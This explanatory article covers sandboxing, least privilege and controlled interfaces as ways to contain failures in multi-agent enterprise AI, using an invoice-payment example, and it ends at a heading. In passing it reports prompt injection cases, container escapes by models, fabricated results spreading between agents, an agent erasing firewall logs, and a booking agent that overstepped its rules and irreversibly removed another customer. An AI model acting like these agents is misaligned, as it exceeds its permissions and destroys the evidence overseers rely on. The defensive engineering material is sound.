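# Interoperability and sandboxing as safety measures for enterprise AI

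## What sandboxing and interoperability mean in an enterprise AI system

Sandboxing and interoperability are engineering measures that limit how far a failure can spread through a company's AI systems. A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, networks, credentials and system functions the software inside it can use. Interoperability is the ability of components from different makers to work together through a shared, documented interface, which is the defined set of requests and replies they use to communicate. A shared interface also lets a company replace one component with another. Neither idea is new or specific to AI, but both matter more now because companies let AI models read mail, run code and act in business software, where a fault in one component can cause another to make a wrongful payment or disclose a file. Regulators use "sandbox" in a different sense, to mean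 a legal trial scheme for new products.

### Models, agents and an invoice

An enterprise AI system is built around a model, usually a large language model (LLM), which takes in text and produces text. An agent is a model connected to tools, so that it can take actions as well as produce text. A tool is a program or service that an agent can call, such as a database query or a payment function. Most agents also have memory, which carries information from one step or session to the next, and credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that prove the agent is authorised to act in other systems.

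*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, adds outside data sources and planning workflows to these parts. Some agents also create sub-agents for pieces of a task. In the agencies' view, each part gives an attacker one more place to start.

Suppose a company uses three agents to help pay its suppliers. A mail-reading agent picks out the invoices from the company's mailbox. An invoice-checking agent writes and runs short programs to compare each invoice with what the company ordered and owes. A payment agent sends the money. All three run on one server under one account, which can access five systems: the mailbox, the supplier records, the ledger, the payment system and the staff files.

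This arrangement is easy to set up and usually works. But the shared account gives every agent all the access that any of them needs, plus access to the staff files, which aren't needed to pay invoices. The agent that reads mail can therefore make payments, even though its job is to read text written by strangers.

Security engineers have terms for these problems. A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system with different levels of trust. The company has an obvious one at the mailbox and a less obvious one wherever the mail-reading agent passes a stranger's text to another agent. The blast radius is everything that a failure in one component can damage or disclose. Because the agents share an account, each agent's blast radius includes all five systems. Least privilege is the rule that a component gets only the access its task requires, and the company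 breaks it three times. A confused deputy is a component with high privileges that someone without those privileges induces to use them on their behalf.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a confused deputy in a setting close to this one. In their scenario, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action runs under the trusted agent's identity. The scenario is hypothetical and doesn't show how often such attacks happen, but each step relies on a common shortcut.

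### Where confinement comes from

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. He assumed the customer could already keep the program away from everything else. The program could still do harm by doing its job badly or by passing the data to the program's owner. Lampson saw no general technical remedy for bad work short of certifying the program, but wrong results at least leave the customer with evidence, which a leak generally does not.

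Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would stop all leaks. Lampson called this rule total isolation and dismissed it as "quite impractical", because even harmless-looking requests to the operating system can carry a signal. His more workable rule lets a confined program call programs that the customer trusts and requires any other program it calls to be confined as well.

In one of his examples, the program encodes stolen data in the bill that its owner has to receive. If the customer restricts the form of the bill, the leak shrinks to a few bits or a few tens of bits, but eliminating it takes much more drastic measures. The invoice company has the same problem. Its invoice-checking agent is useless unless it can send results to the payment agent, and any channel that carries those results can also carry other information. Isolation is therefore not enough, and somebody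 also has to decide what the agents may send each other.

Two years later, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished complete isolation, where no information or control can flow between compartments, from confinement, where a borrowed program gets the data but cannot release it. Their paper also contains the classic statement of least privilege, and their reasons for it still hold up well. Limiting privileges reduces the damage from both accidents and malice, and leaves fewer programs to examine when somebody suspects misuse.

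Saltzer and Schroeder also argued that access should be based on permission rather than exclusion. An allowlist applies this principle by listing permitted destinations or actions and refusing everything else. A mistake in an allowlist usually blocks something legitimate, so somebody complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may well go unnoticed.

Web browsers later applied confinement on a very large scale. Browsers constantly run code from strangers, and around 2009 many began to run it in sandboxed processes with few privileges. This protected the computer from web pages but did not protect web sites from one another, because pages from different sites could share a process. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how Google's Chrome gave each site its own processes. A separate, privileged process checks their requests for sensitive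 data, on the assumption that a page's process may be hostile. According to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*, the feature has been on by default for all sites on desktop computers since Chrome 67, and for sites that users log into on Android since Chrome 77.

The change took almost 450,000 lines of code. It increased memory use by 9 to 13 per cent and page load time by less than 2.25 per cent. It also has gaps, some of them deliberate. Scripts and images that one site includes from another stay unprotected, because too much of the web depends on them. The invoice company is in roughly the same position as browsers before this work, because it keeps strangers' text and its own money in one compartment.

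Site isolation also relies on the operating system to keep processes apart, and every sandbox depends on other components in a similar way. The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. Engineers try to keep it small so that they can examine it properly. It normally includes the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls every program's access to the machine. If several sandboxes share a kernel, one flaw in it can open all of them. A microVM, a small virtual machine built to start quickly, has its own kernel, which removes that particular dependence.

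### Three things called interoperability

Policy documents mostly praise interoperability for reasons other than containment. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, a February 2026 release from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes an argument about growth. According to the release, agents are only as useful as their connections to outside systems and internal data, and without interoperability and confidence in the agents' reliability, the market may fragment and adoption may stall. Whether interoperability also makes a system safer depends on which of three things the word means.

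(The NIST centre behind the initiative was then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, CAISSI, and since autumn 2026 US agencies have written "super intelligence", or SI, for AI. Both new names appear in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The phrase sounds like machines far beyond human ability, but in these documents it covers ordinary AI systems.)

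In its most limited sense, interoperability means a shared data format. Every component writes an invoice in the same way, say as a supplier number, an invoice number, an amount, a currency and a due date. A narrow format leaves little room for misuse, for the same reason that Lampson's restricted bill does, because a field that accepts only a number cannot hold a paragraph of instructions. But every component that reads the format will accept a wrong number if it is correctly formatted. Two components can also interpret the same field differently, for instance if only one treats the amount as including tax. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that in tightly coupled agent systems, subtle incompatibilities make system-level failures more likely.

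A controlled interface is stronger than a format, which only defines what a message looks like. The interface determines which messages may pass and who may send them, and all requests have to go through it. For example, the payment system might accept only one kind of request, to pay a given invoice, and only from the payment agent and below a set amount. The company can then check, refuse and record requests in one place.

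The word "all" matters in that definition because an attacker can bypass the interface as long as the mail-reading agent can reach the payment system directly through the shared account. Both measures are therefore necessary, since the sandbox closes the other routes and the interface governs the one that remains.

However, this arrangement concentrates risk in the program at the interface. That program holds high privileges and serves everybody, which makes it a good target for confused-deputy attacks. If it stops, every payment stops. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, one event that disables several supposedly independent components at once.

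The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data, gives agents and tools a common way to exchange requests. Whether an MCP connection is also a controlled interface depends on what the company checks there. Each added connection is another place to check, and a tool's reply can carry instructions back to the model.

The most demanding meaning of interoperability is that the company can replace one component with another. If the model behind the invoice-checking agent goes offline or turns out to have a serious flaw, replacing it shortens the failure. The new model has to do the work acceptably as well as match the format and interface, because two models can both return correctly formatted output but judge the same invoice differently.

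When tools are easy to replace, they are also easy to add. The Australian guidance describes attackers who publish malicious tools under the same names as legitimate ones, or similar names, and a system that accepts any compatible tool is a good target for this attack. Two interchangeable products may also rely on the same underlying model, in which case a single fault in that model can disable both.

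A company can have any one of these without the others. A supplier's product may have a strictly controlled interface that no competitor's product can use, and a dozen products may share a format with no control over who sends what. Buyers who read "interoperable" on a data sheet should ask which of the three the seller means.

### Error, attack and unasked action

Suppose the payment agent sends a supplier ten times what the company owes. This may be an accident that happened because the invoice-checking agent misread a decimal point. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* cites a warning from the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade body, that highly capable models can fail unpredictably at basic tasks (which the council calls jagged intelligence) and that one such failure may set off others in an automated workflow. Good performance on hard invoices is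 therefore weak evidence of good performance on easy ones.

It may also have been an attack from outside. Prompt injection is an attack specific to language models, in which someone plants text in material that a model reads and the model follows it as an instruction. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker is the agent's own user, from indirect injection, where the attacker owns or supplies the material that the agent processes. The mail-reading agent is exposed to indirect injection whenever it opens a message.

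Chhabra and colleagues cite the EchoLeak case of mid-2025, in which specially written emails could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out sensitive data without any action by the user. They also describe "unintentional" prompt injection, in which a clumsy request or a long conversation overrides the agent's instructions with no adversary present. For someone tracing the cause of a bad payment, this counts as an honest error.

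The agent may also have done something that nobody asked for. In October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI systems. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies call an action "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take it. The agencies had highly capable systems in mind, many not yet released, but the definition applies equally well to an agent in an accounts department.

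GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an Australian example of such an action. An AI assistant asked to book gym classes altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the agent could not reverse. This is a single, low-stakes incident that came to light through a news report, but the Australian authorities saw it as an example of specification gaming, which they had already warned about. In specification gaming, an agent meets the letter of its goal in a way its user did not intend. For example, a payment agent told to clear a backlog might split a large invoice in two so that each half falls below the limit for human approval.

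The three causes call for different remedies, even where the loss is the same. Comparing the amount with the ledger will catch the misplaced decimal point, but it will miss an attacker who has changed only the supplier's bank details. Screening the mail for planted instructions will not catch the split invoice, which involved no hostile text. A sandbox applies to all three causes because it limits what an agent can reach, whatever the reason. With its own narrow account, the mail-reading agent could not open the staff files by mistake, under attack or on its own initiative. But the payment agent has to be able to pay. If it makes a wrong payment within its permissions, it is an example of Lampson's program that does its job badly, and a sandbox will not stop the payment.

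## Tracing how a failure could spread

The people who build a system like the invoice company's need to know how a wrong request could reach the payment agent. They can find out by mapping the system in four steps before they choose any protection for it.

1. List the components. The agents and business systems come to mind at once, but the list also needs the servers, credentials, shared files, agent memory, logs, outside tools, models and suppliers. Sub-agents belong on it even if each one runs for only a few minutes.
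2. Take the components in pairs and write down every way in which one could affect the other. Direction matters here. If one agent writes a file and another only reads it, a failure can pass from the writer to the reader but not back.
3. Mark the paths that the work requires and close the others.
4. Choose a component, assume that it has failed or that an attacker controls it, and follow the open paths until they run out. Everything along the way is in its blast radius. Then do the same for the next component.

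Step 2 is easy to do badly, because people tend to think of a connection as a message. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines a link as any channel through which one agent affects another, including a shared file system. (The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned the study from the Gradient Institute, a research body, and released it as a publication of the Australian AI Safety Institute.) After talking to a selection of companies in mid-2026, the researchers concluded that few organisations were connecting agents on purpose, apart from coding tools that start their own worker agents. But agents working for different employees could already affect each other through shared documents, calendars and code, without anyone planning it.

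The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also think it is not enough to examine components one at a time, because many security risks come from how they interact. They recommend a formal method called System Theoretic Process Analysis, and a related method for investigating incidents. A company with three agents can probably work through the four steps on paper instead.

### Six paths between components

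Programs on one server share its memory and processor, so an agent can bring down the others by using too much of either. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe "sponge" attacks, which do this deliberately. The harm is worse if code escapes its sandbox and reads other programs' files, which may include their credentials. In the invoice company, the invoice-checking agent is the most likely source of these problems because it writes and runs programs.

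Components on separate machines can still reach each other over a shared network unless something blocks the connection. In another of the agencies' hypothetical scenarios, a company gives a customer-support agent an outside scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges. An attacker takes over the component and can use account functions because the agent still relies on permission decisions made at start-up. Little separates this agent from the ones that handle billing and refunds, so the attacker moves on to those.

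**Shared credentials.** If several agents use the same key, a thief who steals it from the least secure agent gets the access of all of them. Sharing also makes failures harder to investigate. Reid and colleagues point out that a company may identify the agent at fault but still not know on whose authority it acted, because the account belonged to several people or to nobody. Giving each agent its own restricted credentials removes most of this risk.

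**Shared data or memory.** An agent can pass on a mistake through shared data or memory without sending anything to another agent. Reid and colleagues' best example is from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents built on several companies' models share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when one invented a contact list of 93 people. A second agent, asked to find the list, created an empty file with a suitable name, and every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list was real. The agents searched for the list for four days, although humans repeatedly told them it did not exist.

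Shared memory can leak information as well as mislead. An agent that serves several people in one session has no reliable record of which information belongs to whom. Reid and colleagues cite tests by Mireshghallah and others in which models summarising meetings between several parties leaked private information roughly 40 per cent of the time, despite explicit instructions to protect it.

A failure could spread through messages between agents when one agent does what another asks. Language models generally learn to follow instructions without questioning the sender's authority, so an agent tends to treat a request from a colleague agent as legitimate. Errors also spread through these messages, and later agents often fail to correct them.

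A shared model or supplier can lead to common-cause failures, even among components that are not connected to each other. Buying from different makers helps less than one might expect. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time.

The table sets these paths against the two measures. Its entries follow from what each measure does when it works as intended.

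| Path | Sandboxing | A defined interface |
|---|---|---|
| Shared machine | Blocks it, provided the isolation holds | Does not touch it |
| Shared network | Blocks every destination that is not on the allowlist | Narrows what can pass to the permitted destinations |
| Shared credentials | Blocks it if each agent has its own credentials and cannot read the others' | Narrows what a credential can do, for example by refusing payments above a limit |
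| Shared data or memory | Blocks access to data the agent does not need | Narrows what agents can write to the data they do need to share |
| Messages between agents | Blocks unnecessary messages but not the ones the work requires | Narrows what a message can contain and who can send it |
| Shared model or supplier | Does not touch it | Does not touch it, though it can make a replacement quicker |

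Sandboxing protects the machine, the network and the credentials much more than it protects the data and messages that an agent needs for its work. Neither sandboxing nor interoperability prevents two agents that use the same model from making the same mistake. That requires another measure, such as a second supplier or a check that does not involve a model.

### Failures that use several paths

In their joint guidance of May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners (six agencies in all) sort the risks of agents into five categories:

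- Privilege risks come from agents that have more access than they need, or whose identity an attacker can steal.
- Design and configuration risks come from insecure set-up, such as checking permissions only once or separating agents poorly.
- Behaviour risks come from what an agent does, whether it misunderstands its goal or an attacker manipulates it.
- Structural risks come from the connections among agents, tools and the outside world.
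- Accountability risks arise when nobody can work out which component or decision caused an outcome.

These categories mostly describe causes, so they complement a map of paths but cannot replace it. For instance, excess privilege may cause damage through a shared credential or through a message to an over-privileged agent. The earlier procurement scenario involves both. With narrower permissions, the same break-in would have gained the attacker much less, even if nobody had noticed it.

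The structural scenario begins without an attacker. Planning, retrieval and execution agents hand work to one another with little checking. A small coordination flaw makes them plan the same work repeatedly, and the extra messages and tool calls strain the system. As parts of it fail, some agents invent results, which other agents accept as true. One agent then chooses a malicious or badly configured outside tool, which sends harmful instructions back into the system, compromises another agent and exposes sensitive company documents.

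This failure spreads first through shared computing resources, then through messages, an outside supplier, messages again and finally shared data. A limit on each agent's resources would have contained the initial overload. An allowlist of tools would probably have kept out the malicious tool, but not an approved tool that was badly configured. Neither measure would have stopped an agent from accepting an invented result, because messages carrying results were part of the job.

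Good records of real failures are hard to find. Reid and colleagues observe that incident databases mostly contain failures that became public, while companies find the subtler ones internally and do not disclose them. A map can therefore show which failures are possible, but it is a poor guide to how often they happen.

The list of components should include the logs, which are easy to overlook because they serve no business function. In an example from the guidance, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs. The agent does both because the company has given it broad write access. The agencies recommend isolating agents so that they cannot write to logs at all, because otherwise a failure can erase the evidence needed to trace it.

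### From 15 access pairs to five

The invoice company has three agents, and each can reach the same five systems, which makes 3 × 5 = 15 agent-system pairs. Each pair is a way for a failing agent to do damage or disclose something. The work requires only five:

- the mail-reading agent and the mailbox
- the invoice-checking agent and the supplier records
- the invoice-checking agent and the ledger
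- the payment agent and the ledger
- the payment agent and the payment system.

Least privilege removes the other ten, including all three that lead to the staff files. The mail-reading agent loses its ability to make payments directly, which was the most dangerous feature of the original arrangement.

The count is a little crude because it treats read and write access as the same. The invoice-checking agent only needs to read the ledger, whereas the payment agent has to record payments in it. If both can write to it, the checker can mislead the payment agent through the ledger without sending it a message. The company should note next to each pair which kind of access it involves.

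The figure of five also depends on the server that the agents share. If the invoice-checking agent's code escapes its sandbox and reads the other two agents' credentials, it can reach four systems instead of two. Only the staff files remain safe, because no agent on the server has a credential for them any more. Unnecessary access is therefore worth removing even when the sandbox is strong.

Suppose the sandbox works as intended and every agent stays within its permissions. An email arrives that looks like an invoice from a regular supplier, with the right invoice number and amount but somebody else's bank account. The mail-reading agent copies the details into a message to the invoice-checking agent. The checker compares the amount with the ledger, finds that they match and forwards the details as approved to the payment agent, which pays the account named in the message.

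The failure has spread from the mailbox to the payment system even though no agent has access to both. The five pairs describe which systems each agent can reach, but this failure moved between the agents. An accidental error, such as a misread amount that the checker fails to catch, could spread the same way.

The company should therefore count message routes too. Three agents can message each other along six routes, but the work requires only the ones from the mail reader to the checker and from the checker to the payment agent. Closing the other four stops a stranger's text from going straight to the payment agent. The two required routes have to stay open, so the company can only restrict what they carry. If it removed the bank account from the messages and had the payment system use the account already on file, this fraud would fail, but a wrong amount would still get through.

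### Containment before efficiency

For the paths that remain, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. The invoice company could keep a manual way to pay suppliers if the agents stop, hold payments for a day so someone can cancel them, and cap payment amounts. Each measure gives up some of the time or labour the agents were meant to save.

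The agencies go further and say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, with human approval before any high-impact action. Read literally, this rules out a payment agent that works alone. Even so, Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard launched a service in Australia in January 2026 that lets some bank customers authorise an agent to complete purchases. The agencies' position is cautious, but it fits the invoice example, where one approved message is enough to send money to a stranger.

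### When the other side has agents too

The map so far covers only the company's own agents. A supplier may also use an agent to write its invoices and answer questions about them. The mail-reading agent would then be exchanging text with an agent that the company cannot inspect or shut down. Reid and colleagues warn that organisations can easily make this mistake with systems built for human customers or suppliers. They distinguish three operating environments by the minimum set of rules that any two interacting agents share.

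In the simplest environment, one organisation governs every agent and can apply all the controls itself. It can require a fixed format for handovers, give each agent a separate identity, recheck authority before every privileged action and make sure shutting down an agent also stops its sub-agents. It should also test the agents together, because a collection of safe agents is not necessarily a safe system, as *When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026) explains for a business audience. These tests should include deliberate faults, such as a corrupted result or a missing sub-agent.

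When several organisations connect their agents under shared rules, each still controls its own agents, but some protection has to come from the contract and the shared infrastructure. The parties can agree on what "authorise payment" means, enforce one message format, keep signed records and allow a cooling-off period before a deal becomes final. Reid and colleagues give the example of a buyer who lets an agent spend up to $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000 during the negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above $10,000. By then another company is relying on the deal, and the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

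The open environment has no common rules. In Solomon's example, an agent searching the web for the best price on materials meets other agents whose owners it cannot verify. According to Reid and colleagues, an organisation operating there can either give its agent a narrow goal and very few possible actions, or run a more capable agent that relies on voluntary standards for identity and reputation. The narrow agent looks like the better choice for now, because no widely trusted body yet issues identities to agents.

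The invoice company belongs partly in this last environment because anyone can write to its mailbox, regardless of its agreements with regular suppliers. It should treat everything that arrives there as untrusted, including messages that appear to come from a known supplier.

Agents can also add paths after the company has mapped them. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration by the security firm Zenity Labs in which a compromised agent set up a new chat connection and then accepted messages from the attacker's bot. They recommend an allowlist of services the agent may connect to, so that it cannot connect to an address just because an outsider supplied it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a register of approved agents, regularly comparing it with the agents actually running, and refusing access to any agent not on it.

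## Choosing where AI-generated code runs

The invoice-checking agent writes a short script for each invoice and runs it without anyone reading it first. The company can run these scripts in several kinds of sandbox, and the sandboxes differ mainly in how much software has to work correctly to contain a script.

Programs use system calls to ask the kernel to open a file, make a network connection or start another program. Linux has several hundred of them, and a bug in how the kernel handles any of them may give a program access it should not have. Some sandboxes block certain calls, some give the program a restricted view of the machine, and others send the calls to a different kernel.

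### A sandbox covers only what passes through it

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent to a computer with an untrustworthy user. The model is the user, its tools are the system calls, and its context, the text it is currently working from, is the memory. The agent's runtime, which carries requests between the model and the tools, is the kernel. An operating system keeps its protections in place when a user falls for a phishing email, and the researchers want agent runtimes to do the same when an attacker manipulates the model.

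Pirch and colleagues examined four open-source agents that run on users' own machines. One of them, IronClaw, sandboxes the tools it calls directly, limiting which files and web addresses they can access, but does not sandbox tools it reaches through an MCP server. They conclude that a sandbox works only if every relevant effect passes through it. The protection is incomplete if a confined program can start an unrestricted shell, call an unconfined helper or send data through an unfiltered channel. NemoClaw, another of the four, avoids most of these gaps by putting the whole agent in a sandbox.

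Before comparing products, the invoice company should therefore list what a script needs to do. A script that checks invoices needs to read one invoice and a few lines of the ledger, and return a result. It should not be able to leave a file that a program outside the sandbox later runs.

The comparison also shows that no sandbox around the script can stop its output from influencing the model. Operating systems keep one program's memory separate from another's, but all four agents put trusted and untrusted data into the same context.

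### Operating-system rules on one process

The lightest option is to run the script as an ordinary process and have the kernel refuse some of its requests. On Linux, seccomp can block system calls that the script does not need, and Landlock can restrict which files the script can read or change and which network ports it can use.

Sandlock, which Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, describe and test, combines the two:

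1. Sandlock creates a new process, which waits before running any of the script.
2. The process accepts Landlock rules on files, ports and communication with other processes.
3. It then accepts a seccomp filter, which refuses some system calls and sends others to a supervisor outside the sandbox.
4. Once the supervisor is ready, the script starts.
5. If the script asks for something that fixed rules cannot decide, such as a connection to a particular host, the supervisor checks the address and makes the connection itself. It works from its own copy of the address, so the script cannot change the destination after the check.

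On the developers' workstation, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a program. Docker, the widely used container software, took about 44 times as long as Sandlock from start to finish. A database ran as fast with Sandlock as without it, within the normal variation between runs, but ran at about 76 per cent of that speed in Docker. Messages that went through the supervisor took about 35 microseconds longer, which is small compared with the time an agent waits for each reply from a model.

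All ten of the developers' checks on files, network access and resource limits gave the intended result. This suggests that the sandbox works in ordinary use, but it doesn't show that the sandbox would withstand a determined attack. The script can still reach every file and address that the rules allow, and it makes system calls to the host's kernel. A bug in the supervisor, or a kernel bug that a permitted call can reach, would defeat the sandbox. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel bugs from their threat model and recommend microVMs for machines that hostile customers share.

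Seatbelt, the macOS equivalent, also enforces its rules in the kernel that everything else uses. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) is reluctant to rank Seatbelt below a microVM without a separate study, because the ranking depends on the attacks one expects. Seatbelt is more practical for developers who need to test native Mac applications, because they cannot do so in a Linux microVM.

### Containers

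A container packages a program with the files and libraries it needs, and runs it as one or more ordinary processes. The host's kernel gives these processes a private view of the files, network and other processes, and can cap their memory and processor time. The program appears to have a machine to itself, but its system calls go to the host's kernel, which all containers on the host share.

*Goldilocks Isolation* (Moore and Zenla, 2025) lists seven container escapes from 2022 to 2024. One of them, Dirty Pipe, was a kernel flaw that left read-only data unprotected and let an ordinary user gain higher privileges. Another, Leaky Vessels, was a flaw in runc, the program that starts many containers, and it let a container reach the host's files. The developers have since patched runc, but the case shows that a sound kernel is not enough to prevent escapes. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security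 Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reports that capable models have also escaped badly configured containers in tests.

If the script escapes its container, it may reach the host's files and the other containers. Even if it doesn't escape, it can use whatever the company has mounted in the container or allowed it to contact.

A program in a container can also slow its neighbours. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) describes an 80-minute test in which one program repeatedly requested memory while up to seven neighbours competed for it. Performance fell in containers because the programs had to wait for the same locks in the kernel. Firecracker microVMs did not slow one another this way, although they did more work at the start.

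### gVisor

Google's gVisor places a second kernel between the script and the host and runs that kernel as an ordinary program. One part, Sentry, intercepts the script's system calls and handles them itself where it can. Another, Gofer, handles file access. Sentry still needs the host's kernel for some operations, but the script cannot call that kernel directly. To take over the host, an attacker would normally need a flaw in gVisor and then another in something gVisor can reach.

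*Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) rates gVisor's isolation below a full virtual machine's because gVisor still relies on the host's operating system. It also notes that gVisor supports fewer programs than Docker does because gVisor lacks some system calls.

How much gVisor slows a program depends heavily on what the program does. In Moore and Zenla's prime-number test, gVisor was almost exactly as fast as Docker, at 366.9 events per second against 367.8. But in a web-server test, gVisor took 220 ms and Docker took 15 ms. Searching for primes requires few system calls, whereas a web server makes them constantly.

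*Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare deployment, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 ms to each new connection and 20 to 40 per cent to sequential file reads. The agents there spent 500 to 3,000 ms waiting for each reply from a model, so the extra time made little difference. It should also matter little for an invoice-checking script, which reads a little data and compares some numbers.

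### WebAssembly and other language runtimes

A language runtime can confine a program without giving it a kernel or a machine of its own. WebAssembly is a compact program format designed for this. The runtime gives the program a block of memory and prevents it from reading or writing anywhere else. The program cannot make system calls and can only use the functions that the runtime supplies. If the invoice company supplied one function to read the invoice and another to return a result, those would be the only outside functions the script could call.

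This protection depends on the runtime's memory checks and on every function the company supplies. A function that opens any file by name would undo much of it. A bug in the memory checks could expose the process that contains the runtime, including any credentials in its memory. The company should therefore run the runtime in a process with few privileges, separate from the agent.

*Nanvix* (2026), which presents an operating system for short cloud jobs, says WebAssembly systems start fast and have low overhead but sacrifice security and compatibility. Compatibility is the more immediate problem for a company whose model writes Python, because libraries with compiled parts need versions built for WebAssembly. WebAssembly therefore suits a small, fixed tool better than code that might import any library.

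### MicroVMs

In a microVM, the script's system calls go to a separate guest kernel, and the processor's virtualisation features keep the guest's memory apart from the host's. The guest uses disks and networks through simulated devices, which are operated by a program on the host called a virtual machine monitor. Firecracker, a monitor that Amazon uses for its cloud services, simulates only a few devices to leave less code open to attack.

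If the script takes over the guest kernel, it controls the guest and everything the company has put there. To reach the host, it needs another flaw in the monitor, the processor or KVM (the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines). The system in *Tracekit Box* (2026) gives each job its own Firecracker microVM for this reason, and because the host can decide exactly which channels to offer the guest. Kata Containers applies the same idea to existing container software by running each container in a virtual machine.

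Moore and Zenla object that KVM is part of the Linux kernel, so the whole kernel remains in the trusted computing base. They work for Edera, which develops a competing product on a different foundation. They are right that microVMs running on KVM depend on the kernel, but a script in a microVM has much less direct contact with the host's kernel than one in a container.

In their speed tests, the effect of isolation varied by tool and task. Kata matched Docker in the search for primes, while Firecracker ran at only half Docker's speed. They attribute this to how the software around Firecracker used its four virtual processors, so isolation itself probably wasn't the cause. Both Kata and Firecracker created new processes faster than Docker. However, *Shielded but Lightweight* (2026) found that Kata had the lowest web-server throughput in nearly every test, and that runc was generally the fastest.

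Each microVM also needs memory for its own kernel. In the *Nanvix* tests, a tiny web server used about ten times as much memory in an ordinary Linux microVM as in Nanvix's stripped-down version. The guest system accounted for most of that memory, so the relative overhead would be smaller for a large program.

#### SideKernel

SideKernel is a microVM sandbox for people who run coding agents on Macs. It uses Apple's virtualisation software to start a new virtual machine for each session, with a small Linux kernel from the Kata project. A small program inside the virtual machine makes the user's current folder available and connects network ports to the Mac. Prasakis assumes that the agent may control everything inside the virtual machine, through an attack or its own error. The credentials for the model's service normally stay outside the virtual machine, where a separate program adds them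 to the agent's requests.

The design favours convenience over strict defaults. The agent can read, change or destroy anything in the folder the user shares with the guest, however strong the boundary between the guest and the Mac. Any port the agent opens in the guest also becomes available on the Mac automatically.

Prasakis used 23 pass-or-fail tests, based on a survey of users, to check whether SideKernel and four other products had built-in ways to do common tasks. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and the other three passed 12. SideKernel passed 8 of the 9 tests in each of two categories, sharing files and setting up the environment, but only 3 of the 5 on networking. It can block all outside traffic except to the model's service, but users cannot add other destinations to an allowlist. The evaluation did not measure start-up time, memory or slowdown.

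Prasakis built SideKernel and scored the tests, and acknowledges the risk of bias. Nobody has formally reviewed SideKernel's security. The tool is made for one person's Mac, so the invoice company would need different software for its server, though it could still keep credentials outside the guest.

### Separate machines

A separate physical machine shares no kernel or processor with the company's other systems, so a fault there can reach only what the network and the machine's credentials allow. To go further, an attacker would need a flaw in a service on another machine, in the network equipment or in the software that manages the machines.

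The main cost of a dedicated machine is hardware that may sit idle. In January 2025, Moore and Zenla put the price of renting a whole physical machine on Amazon's cloud at more than $4 an hour, compared with less than one cent for the smallest virtual machine. A dedicated machine that stays on has no start-up delay, but one script can leave files or running programs behind for the next, so the company would still need a fresh environment for each run.

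*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) aims for stronger separation on a single machine, after incidents in which agents got past their isolation. It runs the agent and its supervisor in separate virtual machines, and the processor protects the memory of both, even from the host's operating system. Every file and network request from the agent goes to the supervisor, which checks it against the rules, holds the credentials and logs what happened. An agent that takes over its own virtual machine still cannot change the rules or the log.

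Airlock depends on the processor, its firmware and everything in the supervisor's virtual machine. On a development board, data throughput between the two virtual machines was 51 to 70 per cent lower than with both parts in one. File-system performance and the delay on small messages worsened by less than 15 per cent. These figures are provisional because the board only approximates the hardware Airlock needs. Abdollahi and colleagues do not claim that Airlock stops an agent from misusing a service it may legitimately contact, or that it closes every hidden channel, a problem Lampson described in 1973.

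### Shared graphics processors

Most large models run on graphics processors, which companies want to share because they are expensive. This weakens nearly all of the boundaries above, because a program that uses a graphics processor needs the manufacturer's driver, a large and complicated piece of software that runs partly in the host's kernel. A container with access to the device can send requests to that driver, and a general filter on system calls has little information about what those requests will do. gVisor has to pass many of them on to the same driver.

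Assigning a whole graphics processor to one virtual machine prevents simultaneous sharing, but the processor's memory must be cleared before the next user gets it. When several virtual machines share one processor, their isolation depends on the manufacturer's hardware and driver.

The software that connects containers to these devices can fail too. One of the seven escapes on Moore and Zenla's list, CVE-2024-0132, was a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit that could let a container reach the host's files. The invoice company can avoid the whole problem by running its scripts without a graphics processor, because comparing an invoice with a ledger doesn't require one. The model can still use one on another machine.

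### The invoice-checking agent at 10,000 runs a day

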